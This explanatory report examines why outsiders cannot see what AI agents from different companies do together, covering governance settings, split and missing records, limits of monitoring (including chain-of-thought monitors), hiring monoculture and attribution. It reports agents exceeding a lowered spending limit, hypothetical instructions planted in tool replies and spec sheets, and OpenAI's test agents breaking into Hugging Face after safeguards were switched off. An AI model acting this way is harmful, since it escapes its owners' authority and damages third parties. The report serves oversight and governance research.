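# AI agents that deal across company boundaries, and why outsiders cannot see what they do

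## AI agents, their owners and the records they leave

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task, repeatedly planning, acting through software tools and observing the result. Companies use agents to answer customers, process insurance claims, write code and bargain with suppliers. Sometimes these agents deal with another company's agent. Each company can keep a detailed record of its own agent's work, but regulators, researchers, customers and often the companies themselves cannot see what the agents do together.

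Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, treat the cycle as the mark of an agent. A program that lacks it does not qualify. They divide an agent into three parts. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, does the planning. A harness turns the model's output into actions and returns the outcomes to the model as fresh input; it can also stop and wait for a person's approval. A scaffold adds tools, memory and access to outside services. (Verbs such as "plans" and "negotiates" describe a pattern in the output. Reid and colleagues use them without implying human understanding or intent.)

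An agent that books a flight might search for fares, fill in a form, receive an error message and try another date. Each step produces text that someone could keep: the instructions, the model's working notes, the request to the booking site and the reply. The saved sequence is called a trace, and people could learn much of what can be known about an agent's conduct by reading its traces.

### Principals, deployers and developers

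An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, finds this relation in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where an "actor" who makes an agreement on the authority of an "author" binds that author to it. A purchasing agent that accepts a price within its authority commits its company in much the same way.

The developer builds the model or the agent product, and the deployer runs the agent. These may be different companies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft, which put OpenAI's systems into its own products but did not develop the underlying model, GPT-4. The paper also distinguishes the tool provider, which runs an outside service that the agent uses, such as a flight-booking site.

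One company may fill all of these roles or only one. A retailer that rents a customer-service agent is the principal, but the vendor may run the agent on its own servers, using a model from a third company. Specialist suppliers now sell agents this way to firms with no technical staff. The company responsible for an agent may therefore hold few of the records it leaves.

### Three governance settings

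The rules that the agents' owners share also affect what anyone can find out. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum shared governance that binds any two agents in an exchange.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. For example, a company's IT help-desk agent might hand requests to the company's other agents. The company sets the rules for all of them and can keep one complete trace of what they do.

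Under federated governance, several organisations place their agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, but each organisation controls only its own agents. Contracts cover obligations, liability and disputes, while the technical arrangements include common message formats, identity systems and shared monitoring. The participants may write the rules together, or a mediator such as an online marketplace may set them. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is still routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a common framework.

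Open environments have no common authority. Agents in them deal over public infrastructure with counterparties that nobody vouches for, and Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. Some participants may adopt shared standards voluntarily, but nobody can require the others to do so.

When a customer sends her own agent to deal with a company's service agent, the exchange includes an agent that is governed independently of the company, and the company's traces cover only one side. A company that built its agent for human customers may not realise this and may still believe that it governs the whole system. Reid and colleagues call the general condition cross-organisational opacity. Logs, identity systems and monitoring stop at each organisation's edge, and they stay separate unless someone builds a way to combine them.

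### What crosses company boundaries today

AI agents already pay for things, but the volumes are small. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some bank customers authorise an agent to complete a purchase, and the merchant and the banks on both sides can recognise that an agent made it. Hobart-Williams (2026), in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, reports that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year and did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors that agent payments would remain "very small" compared with the rest of Visa's business over the following four quarters. According to research that Mastercard cited in July, agents accounted for 0.4% of global e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived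 but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reports that McInerney said in September that consumers use AI to shop but are not yet handing over control of payment.

Procurement is further along, at least on the buyer's side. In the trade press, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals. Reid and colleagues describe Pactum, whose agents negotiate for Walmart, within limits Walmart sets, with suppliers whose negotiators are still people. Freight looks similar. Agents from the company HappyRobot negotiate rates for operators such as DHL with carriers' representatives, who are mostly human.

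Two owners' agents may meet in customer service without either firm planning it, because consumers have begun to send agents and AI-driven browsers to companies' service channels. Shared tool directories connect strangers even more loosely, since an agent can pick up a tool, such as one for comparing products, from a public listing whose operator has never heard of the agent's owner. AI also writes many of these tools. Reid and colleagues cite research from the UK's AI Security Institute in which the share of tool servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

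Routine bargaining between agents is still mostly an expectation. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately; their outward-facing agents mostly did narrow jobs under strict limits. In late November 2026, Baronchelli still described regular dealings between different owners' agents as "what comes next". *When Agents Meet* (2026), by Venkit, Wu and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, opens with a personal assistant contacting three car dealerships' sales agents, but the scene is set in the "near future" and the paper's evidence comes from simulations.

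### One purchase and its records

In an example adapted from Reid and colleagues, a company wants to buy server hardware and gives its purchasing agent a quantity, a delivery date and a spending limit of $20,000. The agent sends a request through an online marketplace to three suppliers, A, B and C. Each supplier has its own agent, with private instructions about stock, target margin and the lowest acceptable price. The agents exchange offers over several days. The buyer's agent turns down A and C and accepts B's offer of $18,000, and a payment network moves the money. Every component of this purchase exists today, but a purchase that combines them all is still unusual. The purchase falls under federated governance because the marketplace sets rules that bind all four owners.

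What each party can record depends on its place in the exchange. A deployer can see everything that goes into and comes out of its own agent, as Chan and colleagues explain, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its service. Shared technical rules also limit, by design, what agents can see of each other. The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for messages between agents, treats each agent as opaque. According to IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?*, agents can work together without revealing their memory, proprietary logic or tools. Supplier B would receive the buyer's messages but not its spending limit.

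Payment standards also divide the information. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what a user or agent has authorised. The checkout mandate, which refers to the items and terms the agent negotiated, goes to the merchant. A separate payment mandate goes to the payment network and the card issuer, and is designed to show that an agent took part and whether a human was present. This selective disclosure is meant to protect users' prompts, purchases and payment details, according to the AP2 specification, but it also leaves each participant with only part of the information.

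| Party | What it can record | What it does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Its agent's instructions, limit, written reasoning, messages and final choice | The suppliers' instructions, price floors and reasoning |
| Each supplier | Its own agent's instructions, price floor, reasoning and messages; the order, if it wins | The buyer's limit and reasoning; rivals' private offers |
| Marketplace | Offers and messages that pass through it, with their times; the final deal | The agents' instructions and reasoning; contact outside the marketplace |
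| Model developers | Text entering and leaving their own models, where they host the models and keep logs | Agents that run on other developers' models or on the owners' machines |
| Payment network | Payer, payee and amount; a signal that an agent took part | The bargaining and the losing offers |
| Regulator | Public prices, complaints, and whatever it obtains on request | Nearly everything else |

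The middle column uses "can" because a deployer may choose not to store what it sees, often to meet its customers' wish for confidentiality. Some cloud providers sell access to language models without logging inputs or outputs, though Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. A provider can also screen every message for abuse as it passes and store none of them, so even close monitoring may leave no records for a later investigator.

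### Visibility

Chan and colleagues use the word "visibility" for information about who uses AI agents, where, how and why. This information is useful only if someone who needs it can get it. Even a detailed trace gives a regulator no visibility while it stays on the buyer's servers.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internals, rather than its dealings with other agents. A researcher who studied the buyer's model this way might work out how it came to weigh delivery time above price, but would learn nothing about whether the three suppliers' agents had matched one another's offers. A regulator with the marketplace's bids and timestamps could start to investigate the matching without knowing how any of the models work. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction between visibility and explainability, meaning whether one can understand why a system produced a particular output.

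A firm's observability tools record and check its AI agents' messages, reasoning and actions, but they cover only the firm's own systems and do not let outsiders see what the agents do. They do produce records that could be shared with outsiders. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can build agents to record their activity automatically and in detail, which arguably makes an agent's actions easier to follow than a human employee's. Visibility is still limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

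### Withheld, split and missing records

The gaps in the table have different causes. Some records are withheld, meaning that a single firm holds the full record and does not share it. Supplier B's price floor and the marketplace's list of losing offers are withheld records, and the number of agent-made payments on Visa's network is probably another. Withheld records can matter to the counterparty as much as to a regulator. In the original version of the server purchase, the buyer's manager lowers the spending limit to $10,000 partway through, but the agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. The supplier sees an ordinary acceptance, while the evidence that the agent exceeded its authority is in the buyer's access system. Outsiders can gain access to a withheld record through a legal power to demand it, an audit, or some reason for the firm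 to volunteer it.

A split record is spread across several firms, and none of them holds all of it. Suppose the offers from suppliers A, B and C all settled within a few dollars of one another. To find out why, an investigator would need the reasoning of all three suppliers' agents and the marketplace's timestamps for their messages. Supplier A could not hand over the answer, because it never had it. Even with access to every file, the investigator would still have to match entries in A's log to the same messages in the marketplace's and the buyer's logs. Reid and colleagues describe a broken attribution chain, in which each organisation has its own records and nobody can join them across the boundary. To make split records traceable, firms need to agree beforehand on common infrastructure, such as shared identifiers for agents and signed logs.

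A record is missing when no one wrote down a fact about an exchange. Under the no-logging contracts, this happens by choice. In other cases, the fact never appears in the text that firms log. Venkit and colleagues ran 4,400 simulations in which one or two persuader agents posted into a social-media-style feed that a network of other agents read. Fewer than 0.2% of the agents' messages acknowledged a change of mind, although the researchers' own probes showed that the agents' choices had shifted. That percentage may not apply to purchases, but a buyer's log could have the same gap. It could contain every sales pitch and the final order without showing when the agent's preference moved from A to B. Because a court order cannot retrieve a record that was never made, such a change can only be captured by recording or measuring it at the time.

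Records can also move from one category to another. Supplier B's withheld trace becomes a missing record when B deletes it under an ordinary retention schedule, and a split record may be impossible to reassemble once one firm's segment is lost. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent's effects may appear long after it has stopped running, so logs may have to be kept after the agent is gone. An authority that can demand records only after a dispute begins will obtain only what the firms happened to keep.

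## Why monitoring inside each firm does not show the whole

When firms delete records or never make them, nobody can reconstruct what their agents did. But even if every firm kept and checked everything its agents produced, there are some harms that no firm would detect, because they lie in how several firms' agents behave together.

### Internal monitoring at its best

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can detect when an agent makes mistakes, attempts actions it has no authority to take, or pursues a strategy that nobody approved. People or other software examine the agent's actions, outputs and any other evidence, and a worrying result can trigger an automated safeguard or a human review.

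In the server purchase, the buyer's software would log every message to the three suppliers and every tool call, meaning each request the agent sends to another program, such as the company's budget system. A second AI model would read the log as it grew. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as common. The monitoring model reviews the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning text the agent writes as it works), or both, aiming to block an action before it does harm. Such a monitor could have compared supplier B's $18,000 offer with the manager's new $10,000 limit and held the order until a person reviewed it.

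AI companies use more elaborate systems to monitor their own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for the company's internal traffic. Activation probes first check a model's internal computations for warning signs. A model-based reviewer comes next, followed by an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and people handle the response.

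Much of a monitor's effectiveness comes from reading the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that monitoring the chain of thought worked better than monitoring actions alone, and that leading models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. That advantage may shrink. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well a model can reason without writing its reasoning out and how far it can control what it writes. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they become more intelligent. Taylor and colleagues, who track the properties this monitoring depends on in AISI's pre-release tests of models, report that many are already weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

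*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. The bank could log every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange with another agent, though at great cost. When the monitor raised an alert, a reviewer who knew the field would have to judge whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory. Even if the bank paid for all this, it would not have all the data, which is "distributed across actors who don't share it".

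Better monitors would not help with that last problem, even if every firm could monitor its own agents perfectly.

### The argument in steps

1. Some harms are properties of the joint behaviour of several firms' agents.
2. Each firm's records cover only the exchanges in which its own agents took part.
3. Nobody joins those records by default.
4. So every firm can monitor its own agents completely, and all of them can still miss the harm.

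A deployer can fully observe its own agents but not the wider pattern across organisations that those agents may be part of. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. They argue that checks on single agents cannot reliably catch failures that arise from interactions between agents.

The conclusion is qualified with "can" because some joint harms do leave evidence in one firm's files. For example, an agent's reasoning text might state that it expects rivals to follow its price rise, and a monitor could flag the passage. Reid and colleagues rely on this in one of their examples, with monitoring across the whole marketplace as the fallback. But an agent may never write down such an expectation, and often it has no reason to consider other firms' agents at all.

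The server purchase showed that each firm's records stop at its own boundary. Even firms willing to share their records would struggle to join them, because the industry has no common format for traces. Srikumar and Nguyen want one that states which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. The least obvious premise is that a harm can arise from firms' joint behaviour without showing in any one firm's conduct, and simple arithmetic is enough to prove it.

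### Three employers with the same rejection rate

Employers X, Y and Z each use an agent to screen job applications. The same 1,000 people apply to all three, and each agent rejects 20% of them.

If the three agents' rejections are statistically independent, all three reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of people, or 8 people. If the agents all reject the same people, the number is 20%, or 200 people. If no two agents reject the same person, the number is zero.

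| Of 1,000 applicants | Rejections independent | Rejections coincide | Rejections never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X rejects | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Y rejects | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Z rejects | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| All three reject | 8 | 200 | 0 |
| Exactly two reject | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one rejects | 384 | 0 | 600 |
| None rejects | 512 | 800 | 400 |

The top three rows are the same in every column, and the employers can see only those rows. An auditor who knew just the three firms' rejection rates could tell only that between 0 and 200 people were rejected by all three.

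More detail from X would not show how many people all three firms rejected. That number could range from 0 to 200 depending on what Y and Z decide, even if X's entire file stayed the same, including every application, score and line of its agent's reasoning. X's monitor could correctly confirm that each rejection followed company policy. To find the people rejected everywhere, someone has to match the three firms' lists person by person, which requires a way to tell whether applicants in different files are the same person.

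Reid and colleagues imagine another joint harm in a market such as energy retail, where many households have agents that shop for the best tariff. One retailer cuts its price slightly, and many agents switch to it at once. It responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest retailer, which then raises its price too. Each household's log shows a sensible saving. This harm is easier to spot than the one in hiring because the retailers would notice the surges, but no retailer's records would show how customers were moving among its rivals.

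### When employers share a vendor

Whether firms reject the same people in practice depends partly on whether they use the same software. Kleinberg and Raghavan called the use of one system by different decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) turned concern about this into a testable hypothesis: if deployed systems share components, each person's outcomes will become more alike across firms. In the extreme case, every company interviews the same candidates and nobody interviews the rest.

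Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, tested the idea on real decisions. They used records from pymetrics, a screening software vendor, covering about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model scored each person's play for the position. A score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend", which the researchers treat as a rejection because employers seldom look further at such applicants. These models were not agents, since they only produced scores and did not act in a loop, but the same arithmetic applies to agents.

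Of the people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10% for all four. Of those who applied to ten, it rejected 4% for all ten. Ten independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8% would reject about 0.02% of applicants from all ten. The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the share of people rejected everywhere they applied exceeded it at every number of applications. In a few cases, this happened because companies used the same model (42 models served more than one company). More often, different models gave similar weight to the same evidence. An applicant could take the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results.

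Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants whom every company turned down was about what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, which gave employers little reason to agree on whom to reject. Real applicants differ in ways that several employers may judge alike, so some of the overlap in the pymetrics data could reflect real differences in suitability.

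The excluded applicants were still suitable for some jobs, however. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, with usable results for 939 people. Even the person with the fewest recommendations was recommended by 52 models. Under a more realistic assumption about where people apply, an applicant would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

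None of the 156 employers could have produced these findings alone. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a study of one employer cannot show whether a rejection at firm A predicts a rejection at firm B. The researchers could test this because pymetrics gave each applicant the same identifier across all its clients.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes the claim that a shared algorithm leads every firm to reject the same people. If firms hire in turn from the candidates who remain, someone the first firm passes over may be near the top of the list by the time the third firm chooses. In the paper's example, a shared ranking leaves a person jobless only if it places her in the bottom 10%. This argument works when firms choose from a shrinking pool. If each firm rejects everyone below a fixed score, as the three employers and pymetrics do, the paper accepts that a shared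 algorithm makes a person less likely to be hired. An employer cannot tell which case fits its own market without knowing how its rivals choose.

### A preference that single agents did not show

In the hiring example, each agent would behave the same way if the others did not exist, and only the overlap matters. Agents that deal with one another can also change one another's behaviour. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025).

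A standard population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked a "name", a single letter, from a list. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if they differed, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt included its choices, its partners' choices and the scores from its last five interactions. The prompt did not mention a wider population, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group. The researchers shuffled the list for every agent each time, so that a letter's position could not favour it. They ran the game with three of Meta's Llama models and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

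Every population settled on one letter. This also happened with as many as 200 agents and with lists of up to 26 letters. Over many runs, some letters won far more often than others, whereas equally attractive letters should have won about equally often.

With a list of ten letters, two of the four models already favoured certain letters when the researchers tested them individually, which could explain part of the result. A version with two letters, Q and M, gives clearer evidence. The researchers collected at least 5,000 first choices per model from agents with an empty memory, and no model showed a statistically significant preference, although one came close (p = 0.068). Yet over 40 runs with each model, the populations favoured one letter over the other.

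The researchers traced how this happened in one of the Llama models. Its agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third. An agent that had just matched its partner almost always repeated its letter, and one that had just failed almost always switched. The agents began to favour M after two failures in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. From then on, agents were more likely to meet partners who favoured M, so choosing M succeeded more often and M spread further.

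This detail narrows the claim, because a tester could in principle have found the tilt by giving a single agent the right two-step history. But the tester would have had to know which histories a population was going to produce, and a negotiation can produce far more of them than a game with two letters. The experiment also differs from commerce in that nothing was at stake in the choice of letter, and each population ran on one model, whereas a market would mix several.

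Baronchelli has since applied the result to agents with different owners, warning that an inspector could examine each agent in turn without finding the bias that the group will later follow. Watching the whole group once might not be enough either, because an observer of a single run would see only that the agents had settled on M, which could easily be chance. The researchers detected the bias by running the game dozens of times, which nobody can do with a real market.

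### Why testing before release meets the same obstacle

Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers must test the alignment of agents as a group. A company that owns every agent in a system can do this, but the buyer in the server purchase cannot put supplier B's agent, with its private instructions and price floor, into a test environment before release. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. After release, a firm also lacks the other firms' records.

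The buyer can build stand-ins, for example by having copies of its own agent play the suppliers. Reid and colleagues consider this a weaker substitute because the results depend on the buyer's guesses about how the suppliers built and configured their agents. Some failures, such as deceptive bargaining, arise only between parties whose goals really differ, so the stand-ins would have to reproduce the suppliers' goals as well as their software.

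In a further naming game experiment, the researchers took a population that had settled on one letter and added agents that always played the other. The whole population switched once there were enough of these agents. For one Llama model, 2% was enough to overturn the weaker letter, while another model needed as much as 67%. A firm that guesses the wrong mix of counterparties when testing its agent could therefore be confident but wrong about how the agent will behave.

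A good test also goes out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of others. Six months later, dozens of agents from many providers are competing there for scarce slots, and their strategies have adapted. Firms could run joint tests in a shared environment or pool their records, but they would have to agree to do either beforehand.

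### Objections

When two companies' agents deal with each other, both companies hold every message exchanged. If a supplier's agent promised delivery in March and the servers came in June, the buyer can prove the promise from its own log. So internal monitoring may well be enough to settle disputes about what two agents told each other.

Even a transcript of the negotiation does not contain everything that matters. Reid and colleagues note that agents told to keep something private routinely give it away, for instance by justifying an action in terms that reveal a private commitment. A counterparty can also infer things from a pattern of refusals and concessions. A buyer's log, for example, would show all the messages but not what the supplier's agent had worked out from them.

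More importantly, the objection does not apply to patterns that span many exchanges. Employers X, Y and Z never message one another, so they have no shared transcript. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, an attacker tampers with a popular tool server and hides instructions in its replies. Within hours the instructions have spread to agents at dozens of firms that do no business together. Each firm has a complete record of its own agent's dealings with the server, but the attack appears there only as one odd reply.

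The server's operator might see all those replies. A stronger objection is that a large developer or platform may see many sides at once. Such positions already exist in the market for screening software. Bommasani and colleagues report that by May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue. Pymetrics held the records that revealed the repeated rejections. The operator of a marketplace can likewise look for coordinated moves among the agents that trade there.

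Such a view is incomplete, however. The average applicant made 1.24 applications through pymetrics, whose records did not show what happened to that person's applications through other vendors. In open environments, as Reid and colleagues observe, no platform sits between the participants, so nobody is in a position to watch.

Someone also has to analyze the data at the right level of detail. Pymetrics's own researchers had earlier pooled applications across positions and found no racial differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found disparities that the pooled figures had hidden. In 10.6% of positions, Black applicants were selected at less than four-fifths the rate of the most-selected group, and the difference was statistically significant.

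A company that sees every side of the agents' dealings could detect the pattern. But outsiders still cannot see the record themselves, so they depend on that company's willingness to examine it and share what it finds.

A more optimistic reply is that agents that each behave well will usually form a system that behaves well, and this may often be true. When three employers screen independently, only 0.8% of applicants are rejected by all three, and the results from the 108 companies in the résumé experiment roughly matched the pattern expected from independent decisions. There is also little evidence that such harms are common among AI agents today, since firms still rarely connect their agents to one another deliberately.

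But the reply has known exceptions. No agent in the three-employer example breaks a rule, even when the rejections coincide, and in simulated markets pricing algorithms have kept prices high without any agreement to do so. Reid and colleagues conclude that individually safe agents "do not necessarily compose into a safe system". How often they fail to is an empirical question, but an employer could not answer it for its own market from its own files, which would show the same 20% whether or not the rejections coincided.

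## Tracing an action to its owner across firms

Someone who notices a harm involving several firms' agents still has to trace it to its source. Attribution means establishing which agent took an action and which principal is responsible for it. An investigator will usually also want to know what caused the action, and the cause may originate at a firm that never dealt with the person harmed.

### Which agent, for whom, and why

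The purchasing agent placed the server order on the buyer's behalf. The order exceeded the buyer's lowered spending limit because the agent's design left out a second check of the limit. If the buyer rented the agent from a vendor, the vendor may be at fault for that flaw, even though the order binds the buyer.

Establishing which agent acted, for whom, and why requires different evidence for each question. An identifier can show which agent acted. Showing whom it acted for requires a record of who authorized the agent and the limits of that authority. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, treats permissions as separate from identity, because an agent's name does not reveal what it had permission to do. Finding the cause also requires the agent's instructions, what it had read, its software version, and some idea of what it would have done under different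 conditions.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility as a chain that can run from a user through an agent and its tools to an outside service. In the paper's example, agent A passes a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on to call a service that returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task. The paper points out that recent research has dealt with who has permission to act, while tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved.

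An auditor who checks a rule against a log may find that the agent complied, that it broke the rule, or that the log cannot settle the matter. Even a long log cannot settle it if the relevant entries omit a detail the rule depends on. To check the buyer's spending rule, for example, an auditor needs the size of the order and the limit in force at that moment. If nobody saved the limit, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent complied, even with thousands of saved messages.

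### One wrong figure in four firms' logs

Suppose the servers cause a power cut after delivery. Agents at the manufacturer, supplier B, the buyer, and the company that hosts the buyer's machines all played a part.

The manufacturer's agent copies an old specification sheet into an online catalogue and drops a zero, so that a server drawing 800 watts appears to draw 80. Supplier B's agent puts the figure in its quote. The buyer's agent compares running costs and orders four of B's servers because they appear cheapest to power. The hosting company's agent calculates that they will draw 4 × 80 = 320 watts and reserves 1,000 watts on a circuit that other customers also use. When staff switch the servers on, they draw 3,200 watts, the circuit breaker trips and another customer's website goes offline.

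| Firm | Its own reference | Time in its log | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Document 7719 | 17:04 | Specification sheet converted; all fields valid |
| Supplier B | Session a3f | 09:05 | Quote sent; power figure lower than for similar models |
| Buyer | Order 2291 | 11:02 | Quote from B received; lowest running cost of the three |
| Hosting company | Ticket 58 | 14:30, four days later | 1,000 watts reserved; request within limits |

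None of these entries would look very suspicious to a monitor. Supplier B's agent might have questioned the low figure, but newer models often use less power. The website's owner can identify only the hosting company, whose records point to the buyer.

Even with all four logs, an investigator would struggle to match their entries. No reference appears in more than one of them. The manufacturer's log uses Taipei time, supplier B's uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) and the buyer's uses Berlin summer time. Converted to UTC, the manufacturer's entry is at 09:04, B's is at 09:05 and the buyer's is at 09:02, because the buyer's clock runs five minutes slow. The buyer appears to have received the quote three minutes before B sent it. Searching for "80 watts" would find only the logs in which someone had stored that figure.

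A planted instruction could take the same route. Someone might hide a sentence in the specification sheet telling any agent that reads it to recommend this model. Supplier B's agent might then rephrase that sentence as praise, in which case searching the buyer's log for the original wording would find nothing.

Errors become harder to trace with each hand-over between firms. If each of the three hand-overs independently has a 90% chance of leaving entries that someone can match, an investigator could trace only about 73% of such errors back to the start (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

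Joining logs takes work even inside one system. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes five agents that help staff monitor computer systems. Each agent writes its own log, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. According to the paper, passing a shared trace reference with each message would make the path directly visible.

Firms would also need to describe events the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, now has common names for agent runs, model calls and tool calls, but the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) says these were still experimental in mid-2026. Searches are much more precise when records are structured. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compared ways of finding out who had delegated a task in simulated incidents. A query on structured records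 returned only relevant entries, while a text search returned about 13 entries for every relevant one.

Logs in a common format may still not show under whose authority an agent acted. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) argues that existing logs record local actions well but are not enough to reconstruct everything an agent did under one grant of authority. A trace usually covers one run, whereas a manager might authorise an agent for a month and hundreds of runs. The paper proposes attaching a lasting delegation number to every event and recording each time one agent passes authority to another.

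### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, during an internal test of the agents' hacking ability. Both firms had extensive records, but they still took a week to trace the intrusion to OpenAI. The incident is evidence about attribution but not about bargaining, because it involved one owner's agents acting on another firm's systems.

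OpenAI had early warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research environment on 27 June. Staff traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that the run could continue. After another alert on 5 July, they found that agents had compromised an internal service, and they took it offline. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, dated from 9 to 13 July. It disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the time of detection only as "earlier this week". By 16 July, the company had reconstructed a timeline and identified the credentials (passwords and access keys) the intruder had touched. It knew that AI agents were responsible, but not which model they ran on, or even whether it was a commercial model or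 one that anyone can download.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask "if they were affected by it", according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. "They" could mean either company. OpenAI had not yet linked the intrusion to its own agents. On 19 July it detected suspicious activity in its own systems, and its investigation found Hugging Face credentials.

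On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke those credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. OpenAI learned from this reply that the intruder was its own agents. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published that day, still reported that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

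Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events but could not name an owner from them. It and OpenAI connected their records through a list of credentials that appeared in both investigations. Nobody had designed the credentials to serve as a shared identifier, and the match also depended on OpenAI finding them and contacting Hugging Face.

Identity records could have pointed to the wrong people, because the agents used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's users. Inside OpenAI, many research workloads shared a single credential for an internal service until the company began removing it in early July. A log that listed only that credential could not have shown which agent took an action.

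Establishing the owner did not settle the cause. OpenAI's statement describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to accounts of agents "going rogue", which treat the agents' autonomy as the cause and obscure OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. Those conditions included safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test and the decision in June to let the run continue. OpenAI's logs can document both without showing how much blame each deserves. (The evaluators METR and Redwood Research also assessed the agents' behaviour.)

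This case was easy in some ways because one firm owned all the agents, investigated them and came forward. In the power cut, four firms would each have a reason to blame another.

### Identifiers tied to a principal

In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues assessed three ways to learn more about agents in use: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An agent identifier indicates whether an AI agent is taking part in an exchange and, if so, which one. A watermark is a hidden mark in AI-generated text, images or audio. Agent identifiers extend this idea to everything an agent does, including its requests to outside services.

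To tie an identifier to a principal, a trusted issuer first checks that the buyer is a real company. The buyer's agent has two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may see. The issuer signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to the buyer's agent. The agent signs each message with its private key, and supplier B uses the public key to check the signature.

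When one firm's agent passes work to another's, the identifier alone does not show what the second agent was authorised to do. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signed delegation token that states the scope of the authority. For example, a buyer's agent could give a freight company's agent a token to book delivery for up to $500. Anyone who later examined a $900 booking could see from the token that the buyer had not authorised it.

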